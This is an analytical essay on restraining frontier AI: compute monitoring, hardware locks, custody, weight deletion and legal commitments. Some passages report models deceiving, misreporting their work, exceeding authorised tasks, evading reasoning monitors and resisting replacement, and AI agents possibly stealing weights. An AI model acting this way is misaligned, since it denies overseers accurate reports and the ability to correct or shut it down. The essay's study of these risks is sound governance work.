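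To make the monitoring possible, each country would have 120 days to gather every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into sites that it declares to the technical body. It would list the chips by location, type and serial number, update the list at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so a country could not hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Governments would not have to take ownership of the chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and in private hands, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely.

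The technical body could monitor the sites with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use, heat and network traffic. It could also rerun work that the operator had declared, and slow the connections between chips to hinder training. If these measures didn't give enough certainty, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

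Most of these tools exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the measures that a halt might need by technical readiness. Regular inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres received the top grade, meaning that no technical obstacle remains. Gathering chips into declared sites received the middle grade because it needs significant work to put into practice. All three researchers also worked on the draft treaty, so their grades are not an independent assessment of it, though cameras and meters are familiar technology.

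Finding the chips is harder than monitoring them. Scher and colleagues expect that sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and that sites with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. The limit of 16 is well below that, so the draft also relies on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

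### Why the draft keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues judged that tracking and verification were feasible, so they did not think it was clearly worth losing all AI chips for the decade or more of breakout time that scrapping the chips and factories might bring. Keeping the chips also gives countries a reason to join the coalition, because members could own and make AI chips under supervision, while the coalition would by default refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders.

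The choice also depends on how capable existing models are. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a cluster is training a new model, but much less easily whether an existing model is doing something dangerous, such as research on its successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that the monitoring would become more difficult, and perhaps impossible, the longer AI kept advancing. Since then, OpenAI has built Astra, whose hacking ability it had feared might be Critical, and the September 2026 proposal puts full recursive self-improvement only one to two years away. If that is roughly right, a treaty signed now would have to police the use of old models as well as the training of new ones, and the argument for leaving all the chips on is weaker than when the draft appeared.

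### Sixteen chips

The limit on unmonitored clusters, 16 H100-equivalents, is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. On the baseline assumptions, such a cluster would need an extremely long time to repeat a frontier run:

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8×10^15 operations per second

5×10^26 / (8×10^15) = 6.25×10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years

Scher and colleagues give much shorter times because they use their own limits and assume the chips calculate with less precise numbers, which doubles the speed. By their figures, the owner of an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10^22 operations, the level that requires approval, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

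One commenter on the draft thought the limit was too strict, since nobody expects the ban to last the 1,980 years it would take to train a frontier model under it. He proposed 64 chips, which would take about 50 years to train one even if methods became ten times more efficient. The drafters answered that the danger they want to prevent starts at 10^24 FLOP, not at 5×10^26.

Better methods are a more serious problem for the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the 1,980 years would shrink to two in a little over six years, and inspectors would have to search for ever smaller clusters to keep the limit as effective. The draft therefore also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chip designs,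 and on ways of training across scattered sites. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. A division of the technical body would decide which restricted projects to ban and which to permit under supervision.

Training across scattered sites matters because the limit applies to each cluster separately. A thousand clusters of 16 H100-equivalents each would total 16,000, enough for the baseline run in about two years if they could work together without loss. The draft forbids owners to link them. Slow internet connections are a second barrier, but a weakening one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites work at Google DeepMind that trained models across separate sites with similar results and about a hundredth of the usual traffic between chips. The need for a thousand owners to keep the secret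 for two years is probably better protection than the slow connections.

### Chips that need permission to run

A lock inside the chip would work wherever the chip was. The simplest version is the kind of firmware licence that PauseAI expects within a year, which Al Ramiah and colleagues call offline licensing. The chip does not need an internet connection, because a new licence can arrive on a storage device. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers can activate later through firmware. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate firmware licensing as having low resistance to tampering.

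Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a much stronger lock, built into the circuits of future chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", and each block would control some minor but indispensable operation, such as part of the chip's addition or the routing of data. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and it refuses to do its job.
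2. The block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs that number with a secret key and sends the result back as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its own circuitry. If the signature is valid, it increases its allowance.
5. The allowance decreases by one with every operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops again.

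In this design, each licence is valid for only one random number, so the owner cannot reuse it. The chip holds no secret that a thief could extract. The authoriser can stop a chip without finding it, because even a chip hidden in a shielded bunker stops when its last licence runs out.

Petrie estimates that 10,000 of the blocks would add only about 0.5 percent to the area of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits next to them. Doing this to 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would take more than 50 million microscopic alterations. An attacker would have much less work if all the blocks had the same design flaw, so Petrie recommends mixing several independent designs.

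No one has reported building such a chip. Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret private project with about a billion dollars. He treats defending against a state that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them as a more ambitious target, but such a state matters most for resumption time. Its engineers may have helped make the chips, and it could assign thousands of people to breaking the locks. Without building the chips and attacking them, nobody can find out how many months the lock would delay it.

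Other assessments also suggest that strong locks are some way off. Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-based control of chips their lowest grade, which covers measures that have no working prototype or have important parts still undefined. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop locks that a capable state would find hard to break in secret, and they had seen no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared. The industry would then have to replace its older chips, which could take about four years, or refit them, which Scher and colleagues hope would take one or two. By these figures, most of the world's chips could carry a strong lock three to nine years after serious work begins. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on firmware, inspectors and guarded buildings.

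The keys need protection as well. A thief who copied the secret key could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were lost, the chips would never run again. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several countries, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring a quorum of independent parties to sign together. The size of the quorum is a political choice. If all five of five key-holders had to sign, no four could restart a cluster without the fifth, but any one could shut down everybody's chips by refusing. If only three had to sign, one holder could not block the others, but any three could end the restraint for everyone.

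### An international owner

Other plans would put computing power under international control. The AI company Conjecture has proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, in which states would jointly do the most dangerous AI development instead of racing one another. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) A more detailed plan from 2026 proposes an organisation that would gather most frontier chips at a few secure sites and allow AI research above a certain amount of computing only there. Member states would use the organisation's AI models on its machines, for purposes it had approved. The plan is based on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority in the 1950s.

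The organisation could respond to violations by cutting off a member's access, first to the best models and, in serious cases, to general computing too. About 30 percent of the members, acting together, could shut down the sites with a remote off-switch. That threshold is meant to be low enough that no majority could shield a dangerous project, and high enough that one government could not abuse the switch. As a last resort, a member could attack the sites with missiles, so they would be built in remote places.

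Under this plan, a member state whose chips had moved abroad would have to start again almost from nothing if it left. But the organisation would have most of the world's frontier chips, a staff and the best models, so it could return to the frontier after a pause faster than anyone else. It would also be free to keep developing AI, since its purpose is safe development and a pause is only one of its options. Anyone who mainly wants restraint to last would therefore have to rely more on its voting rules, which would let a minority of members impose a pause, than on its control of the hardware.

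Third-party control has a precedent in nuclear policy. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, prepared for the American government, recommended that an international authority own or manage all the dangerous parts of atomic energy, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Because a state could still seize the plants on its territory, the report proposed spreading them among countries, so that a seizure would be an unmistakable warning and the other states would have plants on their own territory. The United States took a revised version to the United Nations that June as the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it would have had to open itself to inspection while the Americans still had their bombs.

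### Whose soil and whose law

Every data centre is in a country whose police can enter it. A custodian at an American site would get its authority from an American law, which Congress could repeal. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could gather its chips by eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation. A court would probably uphold such an arrangement against a company that wanted its chips back. If the government wanted them back, the custodian would have diplomatic support and perhaps a contract, but no force. A custodian inside the owner state's territory can therefore detect a seizure by that state but cannot prevent it.

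North Korea provides a test case for this kind of custody. In 1994 it removed about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. They contained an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for around five bombs. Under an agreement with the United States that October, North Korea shut down the reactor and left the rods in a storage pool, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sealed them and monitored them with cameras and resident inspectors.

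The arrangement lasted eight years before collapsing in late 2002 in a dispute over a suspected uranium programme. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil deliveries they had promised, and that December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. The IAEA reported this immediately. By the middle of 2003 North Korea claimed to have extracted the plutonium from all the rods, and American visitors found the pool empty in January 2004.

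The seals could only provide warning, which they did: for eight years everyone could see that the plutonium was still in the pool, and when that changed they knew the same day. The extraction then took about six months, about as long as it would have without seals. Other governments did not use that time. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, when it was too late to take the plutonium back.

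Moving the rods abroad would have made a much larger difference. The 1994 agreement provided for this at a later stage, which was never reached. Without the rods, North Korea would have had to produce new plutonium in a reactor that makes roughly six kilograms a year, so getting the same amount would have taken four or five years instead of six months. Chips at a declared site on their owner's soil are in the same position as the rods in the pool. Chips that are running when the inspectors leave are even closer to use, because the staff are at work and the power is on.

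Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make leaving the treaty harder, but include none of them in the treaty text. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that permanently disable the chips. Manufacturers could build new chips that need continuing approval from several countries. Or the countries could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. All three would still work after the inspectors had gone, unlike seals.

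Suitable hosts would be scarce, though. A host would need enough electricity for a large data centre and enough independence to refuse if the United States or China demanded its chips back. It would also be tempted to seize the cluster for itself, which is the kind of temptation the arrangement is meant to remove. One remedy is to put the chips in one country and the keys in others, so that neither the host nor the key-holders could train anything alone. This would require strong locks, which do not exist yet.

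Private custodians already exist in a sense. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, which could decline to renew the contract. But a company that rents out chips earns money when they are in use, so it has a financial incentive to hand them back when a developer wants to resume. A custodian that is supposed to refuse must be paid for refusing, or at least not lose money by it.

### What outside control costs

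Inspectors are cheap compared with chips. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities worldwide with about 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and regular visits. Even a hundred inspectors at the baseline cluster, at $300,000 each, would cost $30 million a year, less than one percent of what the cluster could earn in rent. Consolidating small clusters would cost more, because some countries would have to build data centres to house them.

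Companies would worry more about their secrets, because a developer that wants to train between the two thresholds has to show inspectors its code and data, and its code is much of what separates it from competitors. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes several protections. Inspectors would examine data on site under logged access and could not remove storage devices, and sensitive facilities would rely more on automated monitoring and less on foreign visitors. But another article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the American and Chinese governments. Read literally, this article could let an American company's training code reach the Chinese government. The sharing is unfiltered because neither government would trust a summary written by someone else. Scher and colleagues admit that verification may leak sensitive information,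 and they accept that risk for the sake of an agreement.

Locks also have a privacy problem, though a smaller one. According to Petrie, each round of licensing sends about ten kilobytes out of the chip, and operators of data centres deliberately cut off from the internet may fear that other data leaves with it. A fault in the security blocks could also stop a chip that its owner was using legally.

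Under third-party control, the owner's largest loss would come from limits on how it could use the chips. It could keep running existing models for customers, and so keep much of the income it would lose by scrapping the chips. But it could not use the cluster to train successors, and its models would fall behind what customers might otherwise have had. Companies whose value depends on their next model would lose a great deal, even though all their machines still worked.

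The custodian's own power is the hardest drawback to estimate. Under the draft, two governments would decide how much computing anyone in the coalition could use for AI training, which research was legal and whether other countries had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, and they would limit that risk through joint control, narrow powers and transparency. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would put unrivalled power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. Barnett and colleagues also warn against waiting, since controlling dangerous AI after its release would take far more intrusive measures.

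Both replies rest on the belief that superintelligence is near and very dangerous. A reader who doubts this will find it hard to justify giving two governments so much authority. The designs also differ in how much power they create. Someone who holds only the keys can stop chips and blackmail their users, which would be serious in an economy that depends on AI. An organisation that holds the chips can also train its own models. The 2026 plan for an international owner tries to contain this power by limiting what the organisation may do with its AI and by letting member states switch its sites off. If those safeguards failed, the organisation would control the world's largest concentration of AI, despite having been created to prevent a dangerous one.

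## The case for deleting the strongest models

Custodians and locks restrict the machines that train and run AI. A developer can also give up the models themselves by deleting their weights. The September 2026 proposal calls for destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, though its author admits that the list is a gut instinct.

### Why delete models that already exist

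Most arguments for a pause concern only future models. The author thinks pausing those stopped being enough in 2026, because researchers now use the best existing models to improve training software, adjust other models and investigate new ideas. As a result, going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than going from 60 to 80. A model that is harmless in itself can therefore still let someone who breaks the pause reach a dangerous capability too quickly.

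OpenAI's later testing gives this some support. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with its November models. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In one test, the model has to find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, and in another it has to shorten the training of a small language model. Mowshowitz calls the gain on the second test a huge jump, but doubts that the tests alone give a good picture.

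The author's other reason is that a strong model also helps its owner's competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private, so customers send requests to the company's servers and get back only the output. But a competitor can train its own model on those outputs, a method called distillation. According to the author, this is a quick and cheap way to get within one or two model generations of the frontier, and Chinese companies depend on it heavily. Deleting the strongest models would therefore set back anyone who distills them as well as their owners.

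Deletion is also quick, which suits the author's wish for limits that governments can tighten. Suppose an agreement permits Model 8, and someone leaks a method that makes training 20 percent more efficient. The authority in charge could order Model 8 destroyed and make the weaker Model 7 the new limit within days, whereas collecting chips takes months.

A list of names would quickly go out of date, however. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz reports that it scored about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on an index of general capability. Neither model was public when the author drew up the list. An agreement would therefore have to define the models by what they can do.

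### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a model removes one of the five inputs. The developer keeps its cluster, staff, cleaned training data, code and recipes. It also keeps the logs of the original run, which record what went wrong and how the engineers fixed it, so a second attempt can avoid some of the same mistakes. With all of this, the baseline developer needs about 116 days to retrain.

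Deleting only the finished model may not set a developer back much. Training programs save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, in case a machine fails. If the developer keeps a checkpoint from the last week of training, it loses at most a week of work. It may also have stored many of the model's answers, which could help train a replacement by distillation.

Smaller models would also remain. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra alongside GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. Mowshowitz notes that the gap between them on OpenAI's own capability index is very small, though other tests show substantial differences. Sol does not meet the self-improvement threshold that Astra meets, so deleting only Astra would have some effect, but OpenAI would still have a strong research assistant.

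Deleting a team's strongest model slows its research on a successor. Suppose the team needs 730 days to develop the successor without AI help, and the model doubles its speed. After the deletion, the team works at normal speed until it has retrained the model. This example leaves out the successor's own training run and assumes that research speed does not depend on the number of chips.

| Situation | Old model back after | Research finished after | Delay from deletion |
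|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept | – | 365 days | – |
| Model deleted, 100,000 chips | 116 days | 423 days | 58 days |
| Model deleted, 50,000 chips | 231 days | 481 days | 116 days |
| Model deleted, 10,000 chips | 1,157 days | 730 days | 365 days |

In the last row, the team finishes its research before it could get the old model back, so it works without the model's help. With the full cluster, deletion delays the team by at most 116 days, however much the model speeds up research, because the team has the model again by then. The delay could be longer if the team relied on the model to run the training itself. Otherwise, deletion adds a year or more only if the developer also loses most of its chips.

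A developer that gives up 90 percent of its chips but keeps its weights can still use its best model from the first day, though more slowly. The proposal therefore combines giving up chips with deleting weights.

Governments could also order the deletion of the data, code and logs. Retraining would then take longer, since the developer would have to collect and clean its data again and repeat some experiments. But much of the data comes from the public internet, and the staff would remember much of the training method.

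### The open-weight floor

Deletion cannot set anyone back further than the best open-weight model, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. By one estimate, the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones, so if governments deleted every stronger closed model, the world would lose at most that much progress.

This falls short of the proposal's target of two to three years. The author expects full recursive self-improvement in one or two years, and adding six to eight months makes that roughly one and a half to two and two-thirds years. Deletion alone would therefore reach the lower end of the target only if the two-year forecast is right. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a developer repeats known work faster and could continue training from an open-weight model instead of starting from scratch.

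The floor can also rise during a pause. If someone released a powerful open-weight model in violation of the agreement, the author would respond by reducing the number of chips that any one party may hold. Deleting models could not make up for such a release.

### Showing that the weights are gone

A developer that scraps its chips can prove it by inviting inspectors to watch, because each chip exists only once. If inspectors watch a developer delete a file of model weights, they can confirm only that this copy is gone, because there may be others.

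Inspectors could still do a good deal. The developer would declare every copy, together with its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if any part of the file changes. Inspectors would check the hashes, watch staff erase or shred the drives, and search the storage records for large transfers. The search would have to cover several kinds of copies:

- **Cloud partners.** OpenAI sells access to Astra through Amazon's cloud service AWS as well as its own, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which presumably puts copies in Amazon's data centres. Each partner would have to open its records too.
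- **Backups.** Companies copy important files to other sites so that a fire or an attack cannot destroy them all. The better the developer's backups, the more places inspectors have to visit.
- **Customised versions.** Further training changes the weights and therefore the hash. Inspectors would have to look for files that resemble the original, which is slower than comparing codes.
- **Stolen copies.** The developer cannot declare a copy that it does not know about.

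An AI could also steal a model's weights. The GPT-6.2 system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that AI agents doing research may have opportunities to obtain them.

A stolen model could run on a small number of chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1,280 gigabytes, enough for a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of that size unmonitored, so it might stop a thief from training a successor but not from using the stolen model for a small group.

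A missed copy would also give the thief or government holding it a model that nobody else could match until somebody retrained one. Chip limits would prolong that advantage by slowing the retraining. An agreement that relies on deletion therefore needs either good evidence that no copies have escaped deletion or a secure way to keep a copy.

### The FTC's deletion orders

American regulators have already forced companies to delete models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, did this to Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC charged that Everalbum had misled users and trained facial recognition technology on their photos.

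The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations, had 90 days to delete them. The FTC then checked compliance in several ways:

1. The company had to confirm the deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury.
2. After a year it had to file a sworn report on how it had complied with each part of the order.
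3. It had to keep records, and to produce them within ten days of a written request.
4. It had to let FTC staff interview any employee who agreed to talk.

The terms did not require an inspection of the company's servers, although the FTC kept its general power to compel evidence. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* notes that the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms when the commissioners approved the order. Everalbum renamed itself Paravision in September 2021 and wrote its own compliance report. The evidence for the deletion is mostly the company's word, backed by the threat of prosecution for lying. That may be enough for a small company with little reason to risk a perjury charge, but it would be unlikely to satisfy a rival government trying to confirm that GPT-6 had been deleted.

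The FTC had made a similar demand in the Cambridge Analytica case, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. It had been more lenient in other cases. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, Google paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion over its privacy controls, but both kept the models they had built. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order an important correction and wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) that it aimed to deprive wrongdoers of technologies they had built by unlawfully collecting people's facial images. The FTC later put similar terms into its settlements with the weight-loss company WW and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

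The order has a large gap as a precedent for AI restraint because it did not stop Everalbum from building new models. The company could train facial recognition on users' photos again if it told them clearly and they agreed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a business-friendly legal group, pointed out that the order also left unclear whether it destroyed the company's intellectual property or only one use of it. A commentary on LexBlog predicted that large companies could collect new data and rebuild such models within days or weeks. Those models were small, but frontier developers could also rebuild deleted models, on a larger scale.

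The order also let Everalbum keep anything that a court or another law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. Frontier developers are usually facing lawsuits, such as the one Florida's attorney general has been pursuing against OpenAI since June 2026, and a court might well want the models kept. The FTC's authority rested on Everalbum's misconduct, so governments would need a new law or the developer's consent to have a legally trained model deleted.

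### A shelved model and a promise to keep weights

Developers do withdraw models, but withdrawal is much weaker than deletion. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, had sometimes misreported what it had done, and had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

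OpenAI kept the most expensive part, the base model produced by pretraining. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and add reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports only that OpenAI hopes to reuse it. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it deleted GPT-6.1's own weights.

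OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It is unclear whether the new model has the same base, but two months is about half the time the baseline developer would need to retrain from scratch, and OpenAI had suspended its most advanced training for part of that time. A LessWrong commentary on the earlier model's system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that a version like GPT-6.1 takes about a week to train. OpenAI has not confirmed that figure, but if it is even roughly right, a company that deletes a finished model and keeps the base can replace it within weeks.

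Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had faulted GPT-6.1 partly for how it reported its work to users, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has not clearly solved that problem. According to the system card, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

Anthropic has promised the opposite of deletion. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company undertook to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It gave four reasons for concern about retiring models:

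- Some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.
- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Most speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Anthropic says that keeping the weights means it is not "irreversibly closing any doors", and calls this a small and cheap first step. According to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model was retired in January 2026 and was the first to go through the full process, which includes interviewing the model about its retirement. In August, the company's *Model deprecations* page still included the commitment to keep the weights.

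Deleting Mythos and Fable 5.1, as the September proposal asks, would break Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights. The aims of the proposal and the promise may still be compatible, because Anthropic did not promise to keep every model running. It could encrypt the only remaining copy and divide the key among several outside parties, so that nobody could use the model without all of them. Restoring the model would take hours if the key-holders agreed and 116 days or more if they refused. This would be weaker than deletion, since the key-holders might give in, but it would save material that nobody could otherwise recover. It would also provide a secure copy, which governments might want in case a thief had kept one.

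### Dismantled warheads and stored cores

Nuclear disarmament is a close parallel. The United States takes its retired warheads apart at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers separate the explosives from the pit, the plutonium core that starts the nuclear explosion. The plant stores most of the pits, more than ten thousand, and the weapons laboratories keep the designs.

The pit is the hard part of a warhead to replace. The United States stopped making pits in large numbers in 1989, when it halted work at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, and has spent years and billions of dollars trying to start again. A government that dismantles a warhead but keeps the pit still has the part that would take longest to make. It can also reuse the pit. The B61-12 bomb, which went into production in 2021, contains nuclear components from an older version.

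Deleting a finished model but keeping its base model is much like dismantling a warhead but keeping its plutonium pit. In both cases, the maker still has the most expensive component and the instructions for the rest. Deleting the base model too is like destroying the pit. This would be harder to reverse for warheads than for AI, because the United States lost its pit factory, while an AI developer would still have its computing cluster.

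A state must also give up its plutonium to get near the irreversible end of the scale that Cliff and colleagues use. Washington and Moscow agreed in 2000 that each would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, but Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 after years of little progress. The two countries had found it much easier to agree on dismantling weapons than on giving up the plutonium.

Stored pits are easier to monitor than stored weights. A pit makes one warhead, and inspectors can count pits, seal the containers and come back to check them. But one preserved copy of a model can become a thousand copies in an afternoon, and inspectors who seal one drive can't tell from the seal whether other copies exist.

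### What deletion costs

Retraining is the easiest cost to estimate. At SpaceX's June price for rented computing, the baseline run would cost about $1.5 billion. This leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, though the developer would not have to repeat all the experiments. Scrapping the baseline cluster would destroy hardware worth about twice as much.

Losing the model's income could cost much more. A developer that deleted only its strongest model could move customers to a smaller one, which many would probably accept for everyday work, but customers with harder tasks could switch to a competitor within days. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI claimed in November that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. If Anthropic alone deleted its best model, it would lose those customers to OpenAI and barely slow progress at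 the frontier. Deletion therefore makes most sense as part of an agreement among all the leading developers.

Safety researchers would also lose research material. OpenAI is investigating why GPT-6.1 behaved deceptively, which would be hard to do properly if it had deleted the model on the day it cancelled the release. Researchers also need older models to find out when a tendency began. The GPT-6.2 system card reports that the model shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of noticing when people are testing it, and that in some tests it is better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Keeping a copy in a secure research facility would avoid most of this loss, but it would also make the deletion easier to reverse.

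Some people object to deletion for the models' own sake. Anthropic lists the possible welfare of models among its reasons for keeping them, but calls it the most speculative. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* discusses why preservation might matter, and notes that Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights but wanted the company to do more. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post, *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, suggested restarting old models from time to time, since this would better satisfy a wish for self-preservation. Another replied that this would have most of the costs of running the models permanently and few of the benefits. Nobody knows whether models have such interests. Anyone who thinks they might has a reason to prefer an encrypted archive to deletion, because an archived model could be run again.

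Anthropic is concerned that a model may misbehave to avoid being replaced. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but it sometimes misbehaved when the scenario left it none. A government that announced the permanent deletion of a much more capable model, one that might have access to its own weights, would create a similar situation outside the laboratory. It would be safer to cut off the model's access to tools and networks before telling anyone the deletion date.

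## The case for binding the developer by charter, contract and law

Scrapping chips or deleting models takes away something a developer needs for training, while a rule takes away only permission and leaves the developer's machines, weights and staff in place. For a developer that still has everything else, the only wait in the resumption formula is the time needed to regain permission. If a ban takes two years to repeal, the baseline developer cannot lawfully start training for two years, even though its chips could be ready within days.

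### What a rule can reach

Rules can cover cases that physical measures miss. A contract or a law can prohibit a developer that has sold its chips from renting others. A ban on models above a certain capability would still apply if better methods let a developer train such a model with a tenth of the chips.

Large companies are easier to hold to a rule than secret projects because they borrow money, rent buildings, file accounts and buy insurance. Few banks would finance a training run that broke a statute, and engineers who risked prosecution might refuse to work on it. A rule also costs little to adopt, because nobody has to build a guarded site or write off billions of dollars of hardware, and the chips can keep serving customers.

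Whoever adopts a rule can usually repeal it. Entrenchment is a legal design that makes a rule harder to repeal than to adopt, such as a clause that a simple majority can add but only a nine-tenths majority can remove. The table lists what the people in charge would have to do to get out of each instrument if they wanted to resume the restrained work.

| Instrument | What repeal takes | Likely wait |
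|---|---|---|
| Published policy | A decision by management or the board | Days |
| Charter clause | A board resolution and a shareholder vote | One to two months in a listed company |
| Outside trust or special share | The holder's consent, or a vote large enough to override it | Days if the holder agrees, indefinite if not |
| Contract with forfeitable money | Payment | None |
| Statute | A vote of the legislature | Months to years |
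| Treaty | Notice and withdrawal | Usually three to twelve months |

These waits are rough estimates based on the usual procedures. They apply only to lawful resumption.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. If the company's models became dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

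Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge with a much narrower promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the most significant update the policy has had. Under the new promise, which is still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. The delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

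The leading companies are usually so close together that the condition may seldom hold, and a delay under it would probably last a few months at most. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had been much less conclusive than it expected. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials are so slow that stronger models are out before the results arrive. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and a single company may be unable to achieve some of the security measures that the old policy implied. In the new policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers stopped while others went on,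 the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. A defence of the change on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was a way of "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

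Competition is a serious reason not to pause alone, but it was nearly as strong a reason in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and already had rivals. The main difference in 2026 was that the company was closer to the levels at which the pledge would have seriously constrained it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relays an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A developer that can withdraw a promise for that reason will probably do so just when the promise starts to matter.

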